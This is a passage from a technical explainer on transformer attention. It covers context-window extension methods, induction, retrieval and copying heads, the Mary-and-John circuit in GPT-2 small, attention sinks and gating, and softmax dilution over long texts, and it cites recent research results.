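Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give two reasons in *Jet-Long*. The first is that slow pairs reach angles that never occurred in training. A fast pair has already gone round thousands of times, so a longer text produces no new angles for it. A slow pair might make only a quarter turn over the trained length. For a query and key that match, its contribution to the score is highest at distance zero and falls to zero at the end of that length, so it never lowers the score in training. At twice the length, the pair has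 made half a turn and lowers the score for the same match by as much as it raised it at distance zero.

The second reason is that softmax divides the weight among more tokens. In the worked example of the previous section, "keys" got 83% of the weight. Adding 10,000 tokens that each score zero would reduce that to 0.5%. A model can offset this only by increasing the differences between scores.

The resulting failure can be abrupt. Tang and colleagues tested the base version of Qwen3-8B, which has a trained length of 32,768 tokens, on books. At four times that length, its perplexity was 79, compared with 8.5 when they used their extension method. The sink also contributes. Oskin kept only the sink and the recent text in Mistral-7B. When he left the sink at its true distance, the loss had risen by 0.58 nats by a million tokens. When he moved the sink back inside the trained range, the loss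 stayed flat.

### Extending the window

The simplest remedy is to slow down the rotation. Position interpolation divides every position by s, the ratio of the new length to the trained one. With s = 4, token 131,072 gets the angles of token 32,768, so no angle is new. But neighbouring tokens are then only a quarter of a step apart, even in the fast pairs that distinguish them. NTK-aware scaling therefore multiplies the rate of pair i by (1/s)^(2i/(d−2)), which leaves the fastest pair unchanged and slows the slowest by the full factor of s. YaRN, a popular variant, also leaves the fast pairs nearly unchanged and adjusts the softmax to counter the spreading of attention weight.

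Other methods keep the rotation but reuse position numbers. Jet-Long leaves the nearest 2,048 tokens at their exact positions. Farther back, blocks of tokens share one position number, although each token keeps its own key and value. At four times the trained length, a block has four tokens. Tang and colleagues compared these methods on RULER, a set of 13 artificial tasks such as finding and tracking items in long texts. These are the scores out of 100 for the chat version of Qwen3-8B, without any further training:

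| Method | 64K tokens | 96K tokens | 128K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extension | 61.2 | 19.7 | 3.0 |
| YaRN | 64.9 | 61.5 | 56.9 |
| NTK-aware, adjusted to text length | 77.6 | 70.6 | 63.6 |
| Self-Extend (fixed blocks) | 73.7 | 71.8 | 68.5 |
| Jet-Long | 74.9 | 72.9 | 68.9 |

Both methods that use blocks did well at 128K, which fits Oskin's finding that distant positions can be approximate. But models still need exact positions for nearby tokens. When Tang and colleagues removed them, the base Qwen3-8B's score at 128K fell from 71.0 to 1.6.

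An extension can keep perplexity low and still fail. Gelberg and colleagues applied YaRN to a model at up to twice its trained length, again without further training. Perplexity stayed steady, but the model could not retrieve information placed far from the question. It performed much like a model that had received only the last part of the text. Gelberg and colleagues attribute this to YaRN slowing the slow pairs, which shifts the scores of heads that match by content. Qwen3-8B's score of 56.9 with YaRN suggests that the failure is not always so complete. Developers who rescale the rotation usually train the model further on long texts, which is expensive.

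A model can also account for distance by subtracting a penalty from each score, without using angles. In ALiBi, the best-known version, the penalty grows in proportion to the distance. ALiBi performed best in the comparison by Haviv and colleagues, and its advantage grew with longer texts. The drawback is that distant tokens get less weight. With a penalty of 0.1 per token, a token 7 places back keeps half of its weight relative to the current token, and one 100 places back keeps less than a twenty-thousandth. A head with a penalty that steep can't use a distant word unless its match is exceptionally strong.

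The remaining option is to remove position encoding. Gelberg and colleagues trained a model with rotary encoding for 14,000 steps and without it for another 2,000, all at the original text length. The model ended with about the same loss as one that had rotary encoding throughout. Unlike the models with rescaled rotation, it could retrieve information from texts twice as long as those in training.

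### What current open models do

The survey *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) reports that rotary encoding has been the usual choice in open models since 2022. BLOOM used ALiBi, but few other models have. Many recent designs rotate only part of each query and key. LongCat-Flash, for example, rotates 64 numbers and leaves 128 fixed. The fixed numbers let the model match content at any distance, and the rotated ones supply position.

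Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture of this kind. *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026) reports that in the version with 31 billion weights, 50 of the 60 layers attend only to the most recent 1,024 tokens. These layers use ordinary rotary encoding with a base of 10,000 and never handle a distance above 1,024. The other ten layers attend to the whole text. They use a base of one million and turn only a quarter of the pairs, which are the fastest ones according to *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026). Going by the published sizes, the slowest of these pairs completes a circle about every 190 tokens, so training covers all the angles many times and a longer text brings no new ones. The models in *Head Dimension Matters* use a similar design and needed no rescaling for longer texts.

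Cohere and Meta have left position encoding out of selected layers entirely, as *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?* (2026) notes. Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, has no explicit position encoding in any layer. Most of its layers are recurrent. They keep a fixed-size state that fades as the model processes more text, so they capture word order without an encoding. The remaining layers use attention over the whole text and get position information from the recurrent layers. Kimi K3's developers extended training to texts of a million tokens without rescaling anything.

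## How heads in successive layers find and copy earlier text

In pythia-1b, the main head for subject-verb agreement gets much of its information from a preposition, because earlier layers have already copied the subject's number (singular or plural) there. Heads often pass information along in steps like this, since a single head can do little with plain token vectors.

Elhage and colleagues analysed transformers with one layer of attention and nothing else, and showed how little they can do. A head in such a model can use only the identity and position of each token. It can learn to raise the score of "are" when the current token is "door" and "keys" came earlier. But it would do the same in "The cabinet with the keys by the door", where the verb should be "is". The whole model amounts to a set of these three-token rules, plus statistics on which token tends to follow which.

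A head in a later layer computes its queries, keys and values from vectors that already include earlier heads' output. Researchers call this composition. If the later head's W_V uses what an earlier head added to a token's vector, the later head moves that information to another token. If W_K uses it, the addition changes which queries that token matches. If W_Q uses it, the addition changes which tokens the later head attends to.

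The residual stream has many more numbers than any one head uses, so heads can add information in separate directions, and a later head can read some of it without the rest. Elhage and colleagues still expect space in the stream to be scarce, because all layers share it. They saw hints that some heads remove information that earlier layers added.

### The induction circuit

The best-understood case of composition is a circuit that lets a model continue a sequence it has already seen once. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, write the pattern as [A][B] … [A]. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A has just occurred again, the circuit raises the probability of B. For example, after "Mrs Dursley waved. Then Mrs", it makes "Dursley" more likely.

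A model needs two layers for this. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that B and the second A share no information at first. Nothing in the starting vector of "Dursley" indicates that "Mrs" came before it, so a query at the second "Mrs" has nothing to match.

A previous-token head, like those Oskin found in the first layers of Mistral-7B, supplies the missing link by copying each token's identity into the vector of the token after it. In a later layer, an induction head at the second "Mrs" has a query that matches any token marked as coming after "Mrs":

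| Token | Mark left by the previous-token head | Match with the query at the second "Mrs" |
|---|---|---|
| Mrs | none | low |
| Dursley | after "Mrs" | high |
| waved | after "Dursley" | low |
| . | after "waved" | low |
| Then | after "." | low |
| Mrs | after "Then" | low |

The induction head therefore attends to "Dursley". The value at that position carries the identity of "Dursley", not the mark, and W_O turns that value into a higher score for "Dursley" as the next token.

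The same thing in symbols, leaving out rescaling and rotation: let x_A and x_B be the starting vectors of the two tokens. If the previous-token head puts all its weight on A, the vector at B becomes x_B + x_A W_V W_O. The induction head has its own matrices, written here with a prime. Its query at the second A and its key at B are

q = x_A W_Q′

k = x_B W_K′ + x_A W_V W_O W_K′

Both q and k now contain x_A. Training can set the matrices so that the last term of k lines up with q whenever both contain the same token, whichever token that is.

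The circuit therefore follows a general rule rather than a stored list of word pairs, and it works even on random tokens. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as one that, when a random sequence repeats, attends to the token that came next the first time and raises that token's score.

Models can also build the circuit another way. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that in GPT-2 an earlier head copies the position of the first A to the second A, and the induction head then attends to the token right after the first A. This requires position information in the residual stream, which rotary encoding doesn't add.

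Muşat and colleagues watched the circuit form in a toy model with two attention layers, which learned to look up labels in made-up lists. In a simplified version, they proved that training can move the weights in only 19 independent directions, however large the model is. The weights grew large in just three of these directions. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another matches the query to that item, and the last outputs the label. The time the circuit takes to form grows with the square of the list's length. The proof assumes all weights start at zero, so it doesn't give the timing for real language models.

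### A sudden improvement early in training

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training to find out how much these heads contribute. They defined in-context learning as how much better a model predicts tokens when it has more text to draw on, and measured it as the difference in average loss between the 50th and the 500th token.

In models with at least two layers, this difference stayed below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion training tokens. In both small and large models, it had risen to about 0.4 nats by 5 billion tokens and stayed there for the rest of training. A difference of 0.4 nats means the typical probability of the correct token is about one and a half times as high. Induction heads formed in the same short period. One-layer models did not develop induction heads or show this improvement.

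The changes in individual predictions are also consistent with induction heads. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at completing "Dursleys" when the name came up again. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter". An induction head would cause this mistake, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Timing alone doesn't prove that the heads caused the improvement, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to let each key include part of the previous token's key. This replaces the previous-token head with a mechanism that works within a single layer. One-layer models then improved too, and deeper models improved earlier in training. In small models without feed-forward layers, removing the induction heads also removed almost all of the in-context learning. Removing them from small models with feed-forward layers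 also reduced in-context learning, but Olsson and colleagues considered this only suggestive evidence that induction heads were the main cause.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no experiments that removed heads from its largest models, which had up to 13 billion weights. For those models, the evidence is mostly that induction heads appeared at about the same time as the models got better at using earlier text to predict later words, judged from as few as 15 snapshots of training. Other circuits that depend on composition could have formed in the same period and contributed to the improvement.

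Olsson and colleagues found heads in a 40-layer model that met the strict definition of an induction head and also matched text less literally. One followed a sentence through its English, French and German versions, attending to the word that should come next. Another handled lines such as "blue pear: 3" and "March fish: 0", where the number depends on whether the first word is a colour or a month and whether the second is a fruit or an animal. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. From all this, they hypothesised that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models.

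### How much induction heads explain

"In-context learning" also commonly means few-shot learning, in which a model solves a new example of a task after seeing a few solved ones in its prompt. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested 12 open models with 70 million to 7 billion weights to see whether few-shot learning depends on the same heads.

One study compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. To find the function-vector heads, the researchers shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output from intact prompts and measured how much more likely the model became to give the correct answer.

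Removing function-vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy much more than removing induction heads did. Because some heads do both jobs, Yin and Steinhardt also removed induction heads while keeping the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion weights, this lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. In models with more than 345 million weights, however, the loss difference between early and late tokens depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads, though the gap narrowed as models grew. The 2022 hypothesis therefore holds up better for this loss difference, the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, than for few-shot learning.

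The two kinds of head may still have a common origin. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around training step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads, and Yin and Steinhardt found none that changed in the other direction. They suspect that induction helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

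*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) tested a model on prompts in which every sum is one too high, such as 2 + 2 = 5, and the model continued the pattern. With six heads removed, it gave the one-too-high answer to 0% of these sums and got 100% of ordinary sums right. The circuit is structured like an induction circuit, but it copies the operation "add one" instead of a token, and each head contributes a different part of that operation.

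In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the removal tests on three models of about 3 billion weights. One was an ordinary transformer, one was grown from four layers by duplicating them during training, and one ran a block of layers twice. In all three, few-shot learning again depended more on function-vector heads.

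Kapl and colleagues also measured the damage at each position in a text, which revealed a weakness in the 2022 measure. Removing function-vector heads raised the loss by about the same amount at most positions, so the damage largely cancels when one subtracts the loss at one position from the loss at another. The damage from removing induction heads grew with position, as expected, since a longer text offers more to copy. In the ordinary model, function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads even for late tokens, but in the grown and looped models, removing induction heads eventually did more damage. How much a model relies on induction therefore depends partly on how its developers built it.

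Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to strengthen induction directly by mixing short random sequences, each followed by a copy of itself, into the training text of models with 130 million to 1 billion weights. Induction heads became more active, but few-shot results on standard benchmarks hardly changed. At a billion weights, the best model trained with the repeated sequences scored 24.3, and the model trained only on natural text scored 24.2. On simpler tasks, such as capitalizing a word, the natural-text model did best.

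When Sabry and Belz removed the strongest 2% of induction heads in each layer, few-shot performance fell more than when they removed random heads. This result may not conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's, because some of the removed heads could also carry function vectors, and induction heads seem to matter more in small models. The relative drop was largest in the natural-text models. Models with more induction activity therefore didn't depend on it more, and Sabry and Belz think the extra activity was largely redundant.

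Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, report that about 60% of the tokens in a popular collection of web text appeared earlier in the same 4,000-token stretch, though many of these must be common words like "the". They gave models of up to 1.7 billion weights a separate output that can point to an earlier token and copy it. At the largest size, a full-attention model with this output reached the ordinary model's final loss with about four fifths of the training. The new models also relied on fewer induction heads, which suggests that ordinary transformers use some of their heads to make up for the missing output.

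These later tests all used open models with fewer than ten billion weights. Outside researchers can't remove heads from the leading commercial models because their weights aren't public.

### Separate routes for tokens and meanings

Copying one token at a time works poorly for translation because a word and its translation often have different numbers of tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights and found other heads that copy whole words by meaning.

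Llama-2-7B splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane". When it is about to repeat the word, token induction heads attend to "window", the next token to write. Concept induction heads attend to "ane", because a model tends to gather the meaning of a long word at its last token. Feucht and colleagues identified concept induction heads by their effect on the probability of a word's second token before the model had begun to repeat the word. A head that raises the probability of "p" at that point probably carries information about the whole word.

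They then removed the strongest heads of each kind and gave the models lists of words to copy or convert. These were the results for Llama-2-7B:

| Task | Without token induction heads | Without concept induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Fails | Still works |
| Translation, synonyms and antonyms | Still works | Accuracy drops |
| Copying English words | Still works | Still works |

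English words survive either loss because the model can copy them by spelling or by meaning.

Without token heads, models also began to paraphrase. When Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token heads from Llama-2-7B and had it copy a literary sentence, it changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines", dropped the phrase "not without pleasure" and rearranged the ending. Llama-3-8B, given a short Python loop to copy, wrote a one-line equivalent. The researchers compare this to deep dyslexia, in which a brain injury leaves people able to grasp a word's meaning but not its letters, as with one patient who read "canary" as "parrot".

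The separation is partial. Some heads attend to both the next token and the end of the word, and the routes differed less for single-token words. In Pythia-6.9B, removing token heads had a less clear effect.

### Mary and John

The text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". To get there, a model has to find the names, notice that "John" occurs twice and choose the other one. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 small does this. This open model has only 117 million weights, in 12 layers of 12 heads. They found a circuit of 26 heads, and these do most of the work:

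| Heads | Where they act | What they attend to | What they contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | Second "John" | First "John" | A signal that the name is a repeat |
| Inhibition heads | Final "to" | Second "John" | A change to the next heads' queries that steers them away from "John" |
| Name-mover heads | Final "to" | "Mary" | A higher score for "Mary" |

This circuit depends mainly on queries, whereas the induction circuit works through keys. Without the inhibition heads, the name movers would not favor "Mary" over "John". Induction heads take part too, in an unusual role. At the second "John" they attend to "went", the token after the first "John". Their output serves as a further signal that "John" is a repeat, and the circuit does not use it to predict "went".

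Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the prediction. As in the pythia-1b experiments, they replaced one head's output with its output from another sentence, this time with three unrelated names. They passed this change only to the part of the model they were testing, to separate the head's direct effect from its effect through other heads. They also checked that name movers copy names in general. When they fed a name through one of these heads as if it had all the attention weight, the name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

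GPT-2 small scored the correct name above the repeated one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences of this type. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model. For the 99.3% figure, Wang and colleagues compared only the two names, so a sentence counted as a success even if some other word scored higher. This probably explains most of the gap.

Some heads lower the score of the correct name, perhaps because this limits the loss when the model is wrong. Others do little until researchers remove the name movers, and then perform the same function. These backup heads complicate every removal experiment, because a head that is important in the intact model can appear dispensable when researchers remove it.

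The explanation is also incomplete. The circuit performs the task about as well as the full model, but it failed the hardest tests of whether it includes every head involved. It leaves out the feed-forward layers, which the model needs to do the task.

### Retrieval heads

*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) looked for the heads that copy a fact out of a long text. In its test, researchers hid a sentence, the needle, in unrelated text and asked the model about it. Ma and Okazaki (2026) explain how to score the heads in *From Interpretability to Performance*. A head gets credit when the model writes a token and the head's highest attention weight is on that same token in the needle. The head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens for which it gets credit.

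Fewer than 5% of heads qualify as retrieval heads. A model trained further for chat or longer texts uses the same retrieval heads as its base model, so the later training apparently builds on an existing mechanism. Some methods of compressing the stored text make models lose facts, and the 2024 study attributes this to the methods cutting these heads off from the text.

Ma and Okazaki used retrieval heads to improve Llama-3.1-8B. They switched the heads off in a copy of the model, collected answers from both versions to the same requests and trained the model to prefer the intact version's answers. On tasks with texts of 128,000 tokens, its average score rose from 46.4 to 48.7. The same procedure with randomly chosen other heads gave 47.2, so about a third of the gain didn't depend on using retrieval heads. The largest relative gains were in citing sources, from 3.1 to 5.3, and in ranking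 passages by relevance, from 13.7 to 18.2. The training examples averaged under 600 tokens, so the gains didn't come from practice on long texts.

Results for Qwen3-8B were weaker. Its score at 128,000 tokens rose by 0.9 points, and switching off heads at random worked slightly better. Ma and Okazaki attribute this to Qwen3 spreading retrieval over more heads, which leaves no small group to target.

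### Choosing which occurrence to copy

A common word may occur dozens of times in a text, followed by different words each time, so a copying head has to select which continuation to copy. Oskin examined how well heads in Mistral-7B do this on four novels. He picked 16 "reader heads" using half of the novels and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. The two selections had 13 heads in common, all in layers 15 to 22.

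The test measured how well these heads' attention predicts what the model will write. Oskin started with a simple program that guesses the model's top choice from word statistics. He then added a rule that copies whatever followed the current token at the occurrence the reader heads attend to. He compared this with rules that choose an occurrence from the text alone, such as the one whose preceding words match best. The table gives the increase in agreement with the model, in percentage points, for the two halves:

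| How the rule chooses the occurrence | Gain in agreement |
|---|---|
| Reader heads | 1.56 and 1.60 |
| Best rule using only the text | at most 0.96 |
| Most recent occurrence | 0.59 and 0.74 |

The gains are small partly because the reader-head rule made a guess at only 10 to 20% of positions, but the comparison still shows that the heads use information that simple matching misses. When the heads were right and the longest-match rule was wrong, the words before the occurrence they chose usually had nothing in common with the current preceding words. After "to pay the", for example, the heads attended to an earlier "to tell the", which came from the same scene and gave the right continuation. The chosen occurrence was typically about a hundred tokens back, though in a tenth of cases it was at least 700.

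Oskin thinks these are the same kind of head as the retrieval heads of 2024. As evidence, he notes that when the model finds an item hidden far back in a text, its attention to that item peaks in layer 15, where the reader heads begin. He didn't remove any heads, so the model's choices may also depend on other heads that attend to the same places.

The heads also attend more strongly when more of the preceding words match. Averaged over all heads in Mistral-7B, a token that follows a one-token match gets 1.7 times the attention usual at that distance, and one that follows a two-token match gets 3.8 times. All 13 shared reader heads show the same pattern, some far more strongly. For one of them, attention rises from 21 times the usual level to 176 times.

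## Where attention goes in a trained model, and what a weight shows

Heads that copy from far back are a small minority. To see what the others do, Oskin examined all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B. He ran the model on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens each from four novels, recorded every head's attention weights at 102,400 positions, and sorted the weights by the kind of token being attended to.

About 60% of the weight fell on attention sinks. Oskin defined these broadly, as the start-of-text marker, the first 64 tokens of each stretch, newlines, and any token that took more than 5% of the weight. The first token alone therefore got less than 60%. The remaining weight was divided like this:

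| Where the weight falls | Share of non-sink weight |
|---|---|
| The current token | 7.2% |
| The previous token | 8.1% |
| 2 to 8 tokens back | 18.1% |
| 9 to 64 tokens back | 19.1% |
| Content words 65 or more tokens back | 18.4% |
| Function words and punctuation 65 or more tokens back | 17.3% |
| Tokens that an induction or copying head would pick | 5.9% |
| Sentence starts, numbers, quotation marks and brackets | 5.8% |

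About half of the attention weight outside the sinks stays within 64 tokens. Halfway through a stretch of text, those 64 are only 6% of the tokens a head can attend to, so heads strongly favour nearby text. With the sinks included, distant content words get only about 7% of all the weight. These proportions hardly change from early to late layers, but the sinks' share ranges from under 40% in layers 0 and 13 to 84% in layer 2.

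Most heads mix several of these operations. For the median head, the largest category accounts for only 23% of its non-sink weight, and Oskin found only one head that came close to performing a single operation. So a label such as "previous-token head" usually describes a tendency, not everything the head does.

A large share of the weight doesn't mean a large contribution to the prediction. Oskin also tried copying rules like the earlier one on other groups of heads. The reader heads had added about 1.6 percentage points of agreement with the model. Heads that attend to the current token, the previous one or those 9 to 16 back added at most 0.08, and heads that attend to distant function words added less than rules that used no attention. Oskin concludes that weight on distant commas and articles works much like weight on a sink. The result for nearby tokens is harder to interpret because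 the rules test only copying. A head that passes on the fact that the subject is plural would improve the prediction but fail this test.

The census covers one model with 7 billion parameters, run on short passages of fiction. Oskin notes that the shares of attention going to the sinks and to distant content depend on the length of the passage. Code, or a question about a long document, could give quite different figures.

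### Softmax gives a head no way to abstain

A head's weights add up to 1 even when no token is relevant. Suppose the head from the worked example runs where no verb is due, and "keys", "cabinet", "by" and "door" all score 0. Each gets a weight of 0.25, and the head outputs (0.25, 0.50), a mostly singular signal with no useful information.

Adding a first token with a scaled score of 4 and a value of (0, 0) shrinks the output to (0.02, 0.03), because that token receives 93% of the weight. If "keys" then becomes relevant and scores 8, it receives 98% of the weight and the head works normally. The sink keeps the head's output near zero when no other token matches well, and its score sets how well a token must match to overcome this.

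Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe a real head of this kind in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. The head attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start-of-text marker. Of the value vectors they plotted for this head, the marker's was the shortest and the apostrophe's the longest, so a high weight on the marker adds very little to the residual stream.

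Oskin's measurements fit this account. In the two layers he tested, spreading a head's sink weight evenly over the last 64 tokens did more harm than switching the head off. Heads differ a lot in how often they are off. The median head put at least 90% of its weight on sinks at about 4% of positions, while a quarter of heads did so at more than 22% of positions.

The first token suits this role because the causal mask lets every later position attend to it. Its meaning hardly matters. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) placed each token of the vocabulary first in a text and looked for the extremely large numbers that usually mark a sink's vector. In seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of tokens produced them.

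Larger models rely on sinks more. Barbero and colleagues counted the heads in Meta's Llama 3.1 models that put at least 80% of their attention, on average, on the first token. The share was 46% in the model with 8 billion parameters, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), sinks also occur in image models and in models such as BERT, which have no causal mask.

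### Why training produces sinks

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that some tasks require an attention sink. In the paper's task, a model must output the average of the earlier tokens' vectors when a trigger token appears, and zero at every other position. If a single layer put substantial weight on ordinary tokens where the output should be zero, its value matrix would have to map those tokens to almost zero, and the layer couldn't output their average at the trigger. At the other positions, the layer must therefore put nearly all its weight on the start token, which has no content.

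Ran-Milo also showed that a model can do the task without a sink if it replaces softmax with a function that can give every token a weight of zero. This suggests that softmax causes the sink, at least for tasks with a "do nothing" default. For deeper models, the proof guarantees a sink only in some layer at some position. It also covers only an artificial task in models without feed-forward layers.

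Barbero and colleagues propose that sinks have a broader benefit, which is to help keep tokens' vectors distinct. Each attention step mixes the vectors of different tokens, and after many layers the vectors could become too similar to be useful. Heads that attend mostly to a sink slow this mixing. When the researchers changed one word of a prompt in Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors if they had also removed the start-of-text marker.

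That experiment is limited because removing the marker can break a model in other ways. In the researchers' own small models, trained with the marker always in first place, leaving it out raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Models they trained on texts of different lengths give better support for the over-mixing theory. Sinks hardly formed with texts of 128 tokens and became common with longer ones, although the models reached similar losses. The theory predicts this because longer texts contain more tokens to mix. But longer texts also contain more irrelevant tokens for a head to ignore, so the result also fits the simpler idea that a sink acts as an off switch.

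Sun and colleagues worked out how sinks form in Llama and Qwen models. The first token can attend only to itself, so the early attention steps apply the same fixed transformation to it in every text. This moves its vector towards a direction that makes an early feed-forward layer add enormous values to a few of its numbers. Those few numbers dominate when the next layers rescale the vector to a standard size, so the vector, and therefore its key, is nearly the same whatever the first word is. Heads can then learn queries that match this key by default. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) found the same timing in Llama-2-7B, where the sink appears at the layer in which the length of the first token's vector jumps.

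Sinks can form without the enormous values, however. Sun and colleagues trained a series of 7-billion-weight models, changing one part of the design at a time. Adding a rescaling step after each block cut the largest value from 3,818 to 520 but barely changed the share of heads with a sink, which went from 46% to 45%. Increasing the size of each key from 8 numbers to 128 had a much larger effect, raising the share from 4% to 46%. The researchers think longer keys leave room to separate the sink's key from all the others.

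Sinks form differently in other models. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traced GPT-2's sink to a learned constant added to the queries, the first feed-forward layer's effect on the position vector, and the structure of the key matrix. Disrupting any of these weakened, removed or moved the sink. Yet other models that lack one or another of them still have sinks. Training seems to produce a sink from whatever components are available, as one would expect if softmax creates the need for it.

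### Gates that remove the sink

If sinks exist because a head can't otherwise stay silent, a model with a proper off switch shouldn't need them. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested this by adding a gate after each head. The gate computes numbers between 0 and 1 from the current token's vector and multiplies the head's output by them:

gated output = output × σ(xW_g)

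Here x is the current token's vector, W_g is another matrix of weights, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A gate near zero silences the head, wherever its attention weights happen to fall. Qiu and colleagues compared several versions in models with 15 billion weights:

| Gate | Weight on first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.03 |
| Separate for each head, depends on the current token | 4.8% | 5.76 |
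| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.80 |
| Same for every token | 36.4% | 5.92 |
| Separate for each head, but never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.90 |

The sink almost disappeared only when the gate could close individual heads at individual tokens. A gate that never closed more than halfway left the sink nearly intact. This is good evidence for the off-switch account, because the gates that couldn't replace the switch didn't remove the sink.

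The table also shows that the half-closing gate improved perplexity while leaving the sink in place, so the improvement doesn't come mainly from losing the sink. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the gate making each head's calculation more flexible. Sun and colleagues found that gates could eliminate sinks with little effect on perplexity. So although Ran-Milo proved that a sink is necessary for certain tasks in a plain softmax model, language modelling as such doesn't require one.

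Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, examined how the gate changes the heads' output. When many tokens attend to the same sink, their outputs vary together in a pattern that follows the sink's weight. In a gated model with about a billion parameters, the gate reduced this variation selectively, keeping 74% of the variation most closely tied to the sink and 95% of the variation least tied to it, after adjusting for overall size.

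Sinks seem to do little harm at the lengths a model was trained on. On RULER, the set of artificial long-text tasks, Qiu and colleagues' gated model scored 79.8 at 32,000 tokens and their ungated model scored 79.5. After they stretched both models to 128,000 tokens with YaRN, the gated one scored 58.8 and the ungated one 31.7. The researchers suspect, but haven't proved, that the sink can't adjust when YaRN changes the rotation angles.

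Kim and colleagues report that Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses such gates. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) say in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* that the full-attention layers of Kimi K3 use them too. They note that Kimi K3's developers published benchmark scores for texts of a million tokens but no measurements of sinks. In their own tests, a gate did not have its usual effect, but the models they tested had only about a million weights, far too few to cast doubt on the larger experiments.

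### More tokens, smaller shares

Softmax also causes the dilution mentioned earlier, in which extra tokens take weight away from the relevant one. In the worked example, "keys" has a scaled score of 4 and a weight of 0.83. With N more tokens that each score 0, its weight becomes

e⁴ / (e⁴ + e² + e⁰ + e¹ + N) = 54.6 / (65.7 + N)

With 1,000 extra tokens, the weight on "keys" falls to 0.05. That is still the highest weight of any single token, but the head's plural signal is a sixteenth as strong. Restoring the weight to 0.83 would require a score of about 8.5. With a million extra tokens, it would require 15.4, because each tenfold increase in extra tokens adds 2.3 points.

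A head can also reduce dilution by giving irrelevant tokens lower scores. If the 1,000 extra tokens score −5 instead of 0, "keys" keeps a weight of 0.75. But Barbero and colleagues cite a proof that the gap between the scores of relevant and irrelevant tokens has an upper limit in any given model, so attention must spread out over a long enough text.

Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, makes the gap between scores grow automatically with text length. He first let a small model learn a separate multiplier for the scores at each length, and the multipliers rose roughly with the logarithm of the length. His method therefore multiplies every score by s log n, where n is the number of visible tokens and s is a number that each head learns. If a token's score exceeds all others by more than 1/s before this multiplication, the token keeps most of the weight however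 long the text is.

In the example, if we choose s so that the multiplier is 1 for the original four tokens, it is about 5 at 1,004 tokens. This raises the score of "keys" from 4 to 20 and its weight to more than 99.9%. That solves the dilution, but "cabinet", which had 11% of the weight, now has almost none. This happens because the multiplier enlarges every difference between scores, including differences between tokens that are both useful.

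Nakanishi tested the method on models with 162 million weights, trained on texts of 1,024 tokens. He sharply slowed their rotary encoding so that they could process longer texts, and did no further training. With his method, the loss stayed low up to about ten times the trained length, while the ordinary model's loss rose. But the ordinary model also got worse on short texts, so the changed rotation, rather than dilution, caused some of its higher loss.

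In *DYSCO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed dilution in larger models. Their test gives a model a long list of links between points and asks it to follow a path, so at each step it must find the one link that continues from the current point. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a single step dropped from over 90% to about 20%. Its retrieval heads still ranked the right link among the top 5% in most steps, but the weight they put on it fell sharply, as in the example with "keys".

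Their remedy uses that ranking. Before each new token, it averages the retrieval heads' weights and selects the tokens with the highest averages. It then adds log β to those tokens' scores in every head, which multiplies their weight relative to the other tokens by β. With β = 10, the diluted weight of "keys" would rise from 0.05 to 0.35. The method improved results on two long-text benchmarks by up to 25% in relative terms, without any training. Because it changes only the attention scores, the gain shows that too little weight on the right passage was one cause of the errors.

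### Does a high weight explain a prediction?

Attention weights are easy to draw as a heat map over the words of a text, with darker shading for higher weights. In two papers from 2019, researchers debated whether the darkest words produced the model's prediction. Both papers covered recurrent networks with a single attention layer, which performed tasks such as judging whether a film review was positive.

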